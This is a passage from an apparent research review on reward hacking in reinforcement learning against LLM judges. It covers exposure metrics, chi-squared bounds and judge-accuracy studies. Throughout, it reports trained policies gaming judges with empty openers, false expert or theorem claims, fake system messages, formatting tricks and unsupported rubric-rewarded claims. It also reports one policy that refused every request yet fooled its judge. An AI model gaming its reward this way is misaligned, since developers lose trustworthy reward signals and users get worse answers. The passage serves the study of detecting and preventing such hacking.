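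The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the judge's errors. Suppose r is 0.9 and the judge's score has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the right-hand side is slightly negative, so true reward may have fallen. A developer can therefore use the formula to confirm an improvement, but a negative result doesn't show that the policy is hacking.

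In long training runs, the formula soon stops guaranteeing improvement. A policy K nats from the starting policy has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^K − 1, which is 147 at 5 nats. At that distance, even with a correlation of 0.99, the judge's score must rise by more than 1.7 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement. A judge that accepted half of the starting policy's answers can't reach that threshold, because a rise to 100% acceptance is only one standard deviation.

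The theorem suggests penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in language-model training, using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the judge. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs under the KL penalty.

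For agents that take many steps, the choice of what to penalize can matter more than the choice of divergence. A small change in each action can lead an agent into situations that the starting policy almost never reached. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, penalizing changes in individual actions with either divergence gave no improvement over the starting policy. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached and the actions it took there recovered most of the improvement from training on the true reward.

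## Training runs that show which judge errors a policy finds first

A KL limit caps how common flips can become, but it doesn't help a developer predict which flips a policy will find. Research on that question grew out of a failed 2025 training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge had a reference answer to each question and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged despite a small KL penalty. When the researchers tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions, about 94% of its responses were the same short opening phrase with no solution after it, and the judge accepted about 90%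 of all its responses as correct.

On ordinary answers, this judge agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did. Testing it on empty answers would have exposed the flaw, but not which phrase would come to dominate the policy's responses. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judge accepted that phrase 67% of the time and two similar phrases 69% and 70.5%. One of those two made up only 3% of the trained policy's responses, and the other was rare or absent.

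A policy may also fail to exploit a known flaw in its judge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested judges on 13 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems. An off-the-shelf judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted bare symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time, but the policy trained with it exploited neither. After they fine-tuned the same judge for grading, it accepted bare symbols 30% of the time and gibberish only 11% of the time, yet a policy trained with it was using both to fool it after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

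### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict, before training begins, which flaw a policy will exploit first. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of a given pattern, and let FPR be the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as correct. A training step with N answers then contains, on average,

exposure = N × p × FPR

wrongly accepted answers of that kind. In their runs, N is 256.

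For example, one starting policy responded to 2.13% of problems by declaring, as an expert, that the answer was correct, without giving an answer. The judge accepted 61% of these responses. At 256 responses per step, that is an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 accepted responses per step. The same policy claimed that unnamed theorems proved the answer in only 0.59% of its responses, and the judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the expert claim first, which had more than twice the exposure. A tester who examined only the judge would have expected it to exploit the theorem claim, because the judge accepted that claim more often.

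The study covers 14 such patterns, which also include bare symbols, gibberish and fake system messages. Lyu and colleagues measured the FPR by submitting one fixed string per pattern as the answer to each of 471 problems. They measured p by sampling the starting policy 4,000 times, about 5% of the number of answers in one training run. A program hidden from the policy produces the gold labels by comparing each final answer with the reference. Its labels matched a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses.

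The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the exposure would have been below 0.03, too low for anything to happen in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the 14 strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and varied the shares so that each string had a different share in each version.

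All three versions use the same judge, so p changes while each pattern's FPR stays fixed. If the judge's flaws alone determined which pattern the policy exploits, that pattern would be the same at every dose.

The idea of planting patterns came partly from *Countdown-Code* (2026). Lyu and colleagues report that it found hacking resurfaced in reinforcement learning when only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Such examples could enter the data by accident. *Countdown-Code* collected about 16,000 examples from stronger models and kept those that earned the full reward under an imperfect check, a filter that can't remove hacks that fool the check.

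### Predictions and outcomes in the main runs

The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. Twenty-four runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and two pools of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested three other judges on the hard pool, and the last three were controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 evaluation problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

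Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's frequency multiplied by its FPR. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. In five, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency.

| Prediction based on | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in six later runs with two patterns | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
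|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone (p) | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pattern that a policy exploited scores higher than a randomly chosen one that no policy exploited, and guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, the FPR alone predicts exploitation nearly as well as exposure does. Most patterns fool most judges rarely or never, so the FPR is enough to rule out many of them. When a judge has several serious flaws, the frequency matters more for predicting which one the policy will find.

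The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because those runs start from only three versions of the policy. Each of the six later runs starts from a different version.

In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. On the hard pool, 21 runs had planted patterns. The highest exposure was at least 1.92 in 13 of them, and the policy exploited something in 12 of those 13. In the other eight, where every exposure was below 1.92, it exploited nothing. This threshold comes from runs with the first four judges, but it also correctly indicated whether the policy exploited anything in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

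A search of the judge would find several flaws that the policy never used in these runs. Qwen3.6, the largest judge in the study, accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of problems. When the brace made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, which would put its exposure at about 0.65, Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation, and none occurred. Similarly, with planted patterns, a policy exploited the original judge from Huang and colleagues' study in one of three hard-pool runs, the only one in which any exposure exceeded 1.92. Policies exploited the fine-tuned version of that judge in all three.

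Exposure also predicts timing. The first exploits began after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 accepted answers with the pattern. If exploitation needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the time, and the data fit this closely. The fitted curve is about

onset step ≈ 280/exposure.

The more exact version has an exponent of 1.03 on exposure, and its 90% prediction window runs from about half the predicted step to about twice the predicted step.

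### Runs with only two patterns

In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer is likely to include by accident. So Lyu and colleagues ran a stricter test with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern appeared more often and the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded the predicted winner and onset before training.

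| Judge | First pattern exploited | Frequency × FPR | Exposure | Other pattern's frequency × FPR | Exposure | Predicted and actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Expert claim | 2.1% × 61% | 3.33 | 0.6% × 90% | 1.35 | 82, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Expert claim | 2.2% × 61% | 3.37 | 0.4% × 90% | 0.89 | 81, 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.5% × 69% | 4.33 | 0.7% × 86% | 1.46 | 62, 40 |
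| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.6% × 69% | 4.55 | 0.6% × 86% | 1.24 | 59, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim | 1.4% × 90% | 3.23 | 1.9% × 30% | 1.43 | 84, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim | 1.6% × 90% | 3.66 | 2.0% × 30% | 1.55 | 74, 50 |

The predicted pattern came first in all six runs. The judge accepted it less often than the other pattern in the first four runs, and the policy wrote it less often than the other pattern in the last two. In the first two runs, the theorem claim came second to a pattern that the policy wrote more often. In the last two, the same claim came before a fake system message that the policy wrote more often, because the judge rarely accepted the fake message.

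These predictions were fairly easy because the leading exposure was always at least 2.2 times the other. Lyu and colleagues dropped an earlier pairing because its exposures were too close for a reliable prediction. They predicted the timing less accurately than the pattern. Every exploit began inside its prediction window, but all six began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

### Why hard problems led to exploitation

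All of the exploits occurred on the hard pool, where the untrained policy solved each problem in one or two of eight attempts. On the easy pool, it solved each problem in five to seven. Twelve pairs of runs used the same judge and policy version and differed only in the pool. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard pool. It exploited none on the easy pool, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

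GRPO's normalization offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, and about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. A wrongly accepted answer therefore changes the policy much more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

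The policy also learns from the pattern's rejections, which lower its average advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of GRPO with only two kinds of answer, good and bad. Bad answers become more common if the judge accepts them more often than good ones, and disappear if it accepts them less often. When there are many kinds of answer, the relevant comparison is with the average acceptance rate, and the expected advantage of a pattern is roughly

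(FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

The expert claim has an FPR of 61%. With q = 21%, typical of hard problems, its expected advantage is about +1.0, so training reinforces it. With q = 64%, typical of easy problems, its expected advantage is about −0.06, so training slightly discourages it. The theorem claim, with an FPR of 90%, would still have a positive expected advantage on easy problems, but only about a third as large as on hard ones.

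Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expected advantage by p to get a refined score. This score also ranked every first exploit at the top in the main and two-pattern runs, and it raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by lowering the scores of frequent patterns on easy problems. For a developer, this means an exposure measured on an easy problem can overstate the risk, and adding harder problems to the training set can make an existing flaw exploitable. However, the evidence that difficulty has a direct effect is inconclusive because the two pools also drew on different mixtures of problem sources.

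### Patched flaws and later takeovers

To simulate a developer patching a flaw, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate (FPR). This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it would have exploited a different one first anyway.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. This delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. In one run, it switched to the pattern with the next-highest exposure. In the other, that pattern was the fake system message, but the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems, barely above the 26% average for all answers. That message gained almost nothing from training, and the policy exploited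 the expert claim instead.

Exposure also poorly predicts what happens after the first exploit. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the leading pattern had the lower FPR, the other pattern later replaced it, starting 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit. Before training, these later patterns had exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, all below the 1.92 level from the main runs.

The expected advantage explains why the order can change. If the expert claim, which has an FPR of 61%, comes to appear in nearly all of a policy's answers, the average acceptance rate approaches 61% and writing the claim no longer earns an above-average reward. The theorem claim still does, because its FPR is 90%. If the policy writes the theorem claim even occasionally, training reinforces it until it replaces the expert claim. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later pattern had a higher FPR than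 the first.

Chance also affects which errors a policy exploits. The two runs in which the expert claim came first used the same judge and the same planted shares. In one, the theorem claim started with an exposure of 1.35 but disappeared from the policy's answers before it could dominate them. In the other, it started at only 0.89, but the policy was exploiting it by step 70.

A sample from the starting policy can therefore help a developer predict the first exploit but not later ones. In a long training run, the flaws the judge accepts most often matter more, as long as the policy keeps producing them. A directed search of the judge can help find those flaws, but it can't show whether a particular policy will produce them.

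### How many answers to sample before training

A developer can limit exposure without a list of patterns by sampling answers from the starting policy and counting the wrong ones that the judge accepts. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains none. By the rule of three, the policy produces such answers at a rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A training step with 256 answers then contains at most

256 × 0.003 ≈ 0.77

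of them on average. This is below 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs. With a clean sample of only 300 answers, the limit on the rate is 1% and the limit on exposure is 2.56, which is too high to rule out an exploit. The limit falls to 1.92 at 400 answers.

An exposure of exactly 1.92 corresponds to a rate of 0.75%. At that rate, about one in ten samples of size 300 would contain no accepted wrong answers, compared with about one in 2,000 samples of size 1,000.

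The limit covers all kinds of wrong answer together, including patterns nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over testing fixed strings. The count will rarely be zero, because even good judges accept some honest mistakes. The developer can then group the accepted answers by type and estimate an exposure for each. If 1,000 answers include five of one type, the estimated exposure is 1.3 and the 95% upper limit is 2.7, so the developer would need a larger sample to decide whether that type is dangerous. The answers should be responses to the training problems from the exact model that will enter reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning and problem difficulty both affect the result.

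A judge that meets the 0.77 limit may still be exploited in a longer run. Extending the fitted curve to an exposure of 0.77 gives an onset around step 370, and these experiments ran for only 300 steps. The estimate is rough because no first exploit had an exposure that low, but it suggests that the 1.92 level partly reflects the length of the runs. The later takeovers also started from exposures not far above 0.77.

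### Other policies and less obvious flaws

Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on mathematics problems for 300 steps, using patterns they had planted themselves. The dose experiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because its result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The patterns are also degenerate answers that contain no mathematics, so they are very different from paraphrases and format changes.

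The timing formula may not carry over to other training setups. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the point where half of their answers were hacks. The same starting policy could also reach that point at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and chance. These results don't contradict the ranking by exposure, because Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, while Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where all those settings are the same for every pattern. To predict the onset in a new setup, Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for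 estimates from five real runs of the target setup.

Exposure also doesn't predict how much damage an exploit will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy added it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the checker's false positive rate was very low at the start.

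For flaws of style, the closest experiment is by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and health questions, and added a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the policy began exploiting the bonus somewhere between step 68 and step 478. It never did so in the other two, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in those runs. The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size can't explain the differences in onset.

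They also found that policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if it already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training on the legitimate part of the reward makes such a feature more common as a side effect. Exposure doesn't capture this because it assumes that a pattern is a complete answer and always wrong. A style can accompany both correct and wrong answers, so a developer who wants to predict stylistic hacking would also need to measure how the style relates to quality.

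Meaning-preserving flips can emerge without anyone planting them. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs, 12 of which used GPT-4o to grade answers to factual questions. In one of those 12, the judged accuracy suddenly rose at about step 400. The policy had begun to use headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. On 150 questions not used in training, the judge marked 31% of the policy's final answers as correct, but only 7% contained the reference answer. Running the judge five times gave almost the same scores, so noise in its verdicts does not explain the gap.

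Su then asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to other models' answers without changing their content. This raised the judged accuracy of models that had not learned the trick by 7 to 13 percentage points. Nobody separately checked that the content stayed the same, so changes in substance may explain some of the increase. The same judge graded all 12 runs, but only one policy found the judge's weakness for formatting. It took about 400 steps, so a 300-step experiment would have missed it.

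## Training runs that compare a judge's test scores with the outcome

Lyu and colleagues needed exposure, which combines the judge's errors with the policy's habits, to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. The judge's false-positive rate alone did not predict this in any of their four runs with a patched flaw. Developers usually choose a judge with less information than that, such as a single accuracy score from a benchmark. Several 2026 studies scored judges before training, trained policies against them, and checked whether the judges with better scores produced better policies. Most of these scores measure accuracy or agreement with a trusted judge, not invariance to rewriting, so the studies give only indirect evidence about what an invariance rate predicts.

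### Judges that separate right answers from wrong ones

Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge accepted an answer if the reward reached a threshold, which Wang set before training so that 80% of correct answers were accepted. The study covers eight judges in 12 policy–judge pairs, with two to four runs per pair and no KL penalty.

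These are the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy on held-out problems was 0.33 before training:

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 0.33 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 0.25 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 0.30 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 0.21 |
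| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45%, 91% | 0.11 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 0.02 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 0.09 |

The AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for exposure, but here it measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the policy's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 during training in any of the 12 pairs.

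Flat accuracy could also mean that the runs were too short or the policies too weak to learn. Wang therefore repeated the training with gold labels as the reward, with two runs per policy. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The steep drops in the table can be, because the smaller policy's accuracy was still 0.32 after 150 steps with gold labels.

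A developer who watched only the training answers could have missed all this. The accuracy of those answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs, from 0.24 to 0.39 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy. Wang checked four of these pairs and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its single most likely answer, whose accuracy had barely changed. The same thing happened early in training with gold labels.

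To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculates a fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (FPR during training − FPR before) / (1 − FPR before).

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before and 1 if it accepts all of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, it ended at (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37. Across the 12 pairs, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC, so better judges tended to be harder to exploit. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and Wang notes that it should be even wider because the pairs share judges and policies. Judges with the same initial AUC can also end with quite different fooled fractions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge both started with an AUC of 0.84, but their fooled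 fractions ended at 0.82 and 0.67.

AUC was a weaker predictor of how soon exploitation began, with a correlation of 0.51 and an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Another theory is that a judge resists exploitation for longer when it is more capable relative to the policy. Wang tested this with two comparisons chosen in advance, and both went against it. One compared the 0.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to the 1.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The first pair had the larger gap in capability, yet its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the second pair.

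By then, the first pair's policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point. The second pair's had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats, although only two of its four runs recorded the distance. A developer who stopped both at ten nats would have stopped the first too late and the second earlier than necessary. The KL bound doesn't help choose a stopping point, because with a starting flip rate of 1% it is already uninformative at five nats.

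Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. The most promising of eight candidates was the slope that relates the judge's raw score to the chance that an answer is correct. Across eight of the pairs, its correlation with final exploitation was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then froze the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges without looking at interim results. AUC put all three in the right order, while the slope got one comparison wrong. A random ranking of three judges is right one time in six, so the test was inconclusive, though it does illustrate how easily a predictor chosen from several candidates can look better than it is.

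### Judges that agree with a trusted judge

For tasks with no checkable answer, researchers often use a stronger AI model as the source of gold labels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold-standard judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote their reasoning before scoring, and others scored directly. The researchers then trained policies with each judge and had the gold-standard judge grade the results.

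| Judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with grading criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Low |

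The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The four judges' scores are within five points of each other, and training with the highest-scoring judge still produced policies with low gold-standard scores. In the runs marked "low", the policies earned nearly the maximum reward from the judge used to train them. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with non-reasoning judges didn't prevent this.

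The "high" result overstates how good the policy was. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused the user's request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. Gold-standard scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the policy found this strategy late. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to counter the strategy, but it still worked.

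The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, compares answers in pairs. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. Policies built on two other base models did not do as well, so the outcome depended on the policy as well as the judge.

An AI model's verdict is not always a safe gold label, because a judge that learns to imitate that model's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots. A policy that fools the judge will then tend to fool the model too. High agreement between the two on ordinary answers does not show whether they share these blind spots.

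*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about reasoning judges. The researchers trained policies to write stories by having a judge pick the better of two new stories and moving the policy toward the winner. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that answered directly at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold-standard judge. The advantage was statistically clear in five.

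Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. First, Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether the final verdict was right, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained in a similar way also produced poor policies. Second, the gold-standard judge was a reasoning model in the study by Liu and colleagues but a model that answered directly in the study by Raychev and colleagues. In both studies, the policies with the highest ratings came from judges that worked in the same way as the gold-standard judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences might explain part of their result. When they asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a direct-answer judge in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories on which a top rating was based opened with the same line.

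Accuracy was also a poor guide to which version of a single judge would train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was saved at several points in its training, and each version was used to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

One reason for such reversals is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. A similar 1.7-billion-parameter judge spread its rewards more widely and produced the best policy in the comparison. The paper checked the rewards on only eight groups of four answers per judge, but the mechanism follows from GRPO's advantage formula.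 The accuracy test did not detect this problem, and an invariance test would not detect it either.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted improvement better, which is another reason to test a judge on the training problems themselves.

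### Studies that measure stability as well

Training studies that also measure a judge's invariance are harder to find. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained policies on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They measured how often a judge repeated its verdict across five runs on the same input, and how often the verdict stayed the same under strict, neutral and lenient instructions. Both tests leave the policy's answer unchanged. The second is also not a pure invariance test, because the verdict on a borderline answer arguably should depend on how strict the instructions are.

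They then varied how the judge gave its verdicts. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more stable than true-or-false verdicts on both tests in seven of eight settings, and they produced the better policy in ten of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. This is the study's clearest case of a good outcome accompanying higher stability but not higher accuracy. But the ratings also produced fewer ties between answers, which gave GRPO more to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues offer this as the explanation.

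Their other comparisons don't separate the possible causes. Judges that gave a verdict first and an explanation afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 cases. This format usually held up best when the instructions changed, but it was also the most accurate in five of eight settings. Judges that gave a verdict with no explanation were the most repeatable, but they produced the best policy in only three cases. Most differences between policies were small, and another AI model graded the policies.

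One of Wang's candidate predictors was a measure of false positives after rewriting, which is closer to an invariance test. In the eight pairs used for screening, its correlation with final exploitation was 0.60, compared with 0.76 for AUC and 0.71 for the false-positive rate without rewriting. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Wang didn't include the measure in the blind test. These results give no sign that a rewriting test predicts exploitation better than plain accuracy does.

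Tiwari and colleagues measured both invariance to rewrites and the training outcome for one judge, the Qwen process reward model. Its scores barely changed under fixed rewrites, but it was completely fooled in training. This case shows that high invariance on sampled rewrites doesn't prevent exploitation. To find out whether more invariant judges are exploited less, researchers would need to test many judges on rewritten answers and then use each one for training.

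### An instructed attacker and an ordinary policy

A tester without the budget for a training run might use an attacker instead, but this can make a judge look much worse than it would be in ordinary use. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It tests rubrics, the lists of grading criteria that AI models increasingly write for judges to apply. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. In one task, the question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence contained no prevention trials. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer asserting that figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

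In the main test, an attacking model read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not. The rubric failed if the attacker's answer broke the task's honesty rules and scored at least as well as the honest one. Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. They failed on 36% to 98% of 45 hard tasks, which the researchers selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them.

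Qin and colleagues then removed the attacker for 18 of the hard tasks. An ordinary model, which never saw the rubric, wrote five answers to each question, and the judge used the rubric to pick one. The judge picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks that had one; in the other five, every answer was dishonest. As a result, 27.8% of the selected answers were dishonest, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Selecting with flawed rubrics therefore still favored honest answers when nobody was trying to exploit them.

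A perfect record on only 13 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 21%. Five answers per question also provide very little selection pressure. A policy starts out much like the ordinary model but changes during training. If the rubric rewards an unsupported claim and the policy occasionally makes one, training can move the policy toward the attacker's behavior even if nobody instructs it to be dishonest. Qin and colleagues didn't run that experiment, so neither of their figures is a forecast for training.

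Their failure rates also depend on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. When they changed only that model and kept the same 45 attacks and scores, the failure rate was 33%, 67% or 76%.

### Why a perfectly invariant judge can still be exploited

Suppose a policy can't solve a problem. In 90% of attempts it makes a mistake that the judge catches, and in the other 10% a different mistake that the judge misses. The judge's verdict depends only on the content of the solution, so paraphrases, typos and layout changes never affect it. Average-case, worst-of-N and worst-case invariance over these rewrites are all 100%. Training rewards the second mistake and discourages the first, until the policy makes the second every time. The judge's false-positive rate on this problem has then risen from 10% to 100%, although rewording still never changes its verdict.

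Most of the answers that fooled Wang's judges were of this kind. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 answers that the judges had accepted and an automatic check had marked as wrong. In 127, the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the policy had misread the problem. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. Rewording the solution would leave the sum wrong, so a judge that accepts every version of it is perfectly invariant on that item.

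These answers weren't especially long or strange. With all but one judge, they were shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected. The policies already wrote such answers before reinforcement learning, and the judges accepted some of them. Training made them more common. Wang checked this on 324 problems that both policies had failed in every attempt before training. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the fooled fraction on these problems rose from 0.49 in the first 50 steps to 0.83 in steps 101 to 150, so the policy was writing more convincing wrong answers to the same problems.

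Wording contributed to the exploitation. In one run with a Llama judge, the policy changed how it stated its final answer, and wrong answers in the new format fooled the judge 95% of the time, compared with 81% in the old format. A judge that ignored the format might have removed that difference, but most of the exploitation would have remained.

The rubric experiments support the same conclusion. Qin and colleagues replaced the judge with two other models on 60 sets of answers, and the decision about whether the rubric had failed never changed. Only ten of the 60 attacks broke the honesty rules, so this was a weak test. Still, if a rubric gives full marks for an unsupported claim, a judge that applies the rubric consistently will keep rewarding that claim.

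Some exploitation depends on wording, and invariance would help in those cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a contract-review agent and kept the versions that a judge scored highest. The judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer began to add a fixed preamble full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.

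This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because it is one author's account of a production system, with single runs on mostly small test sets and no published figures for the agent's precision. Wahi also reports that the same kind of judge had failed correct explanations because they lacked an expected phrase, so part of the increase may have come from the judge passing correct explanations it would previously have failed. The case does show that an optimizer can find words that raise a judge's scores even when no model's weights change. A test that added and removed those words while keeping the explanation the same could have revealed the weakness in advance.

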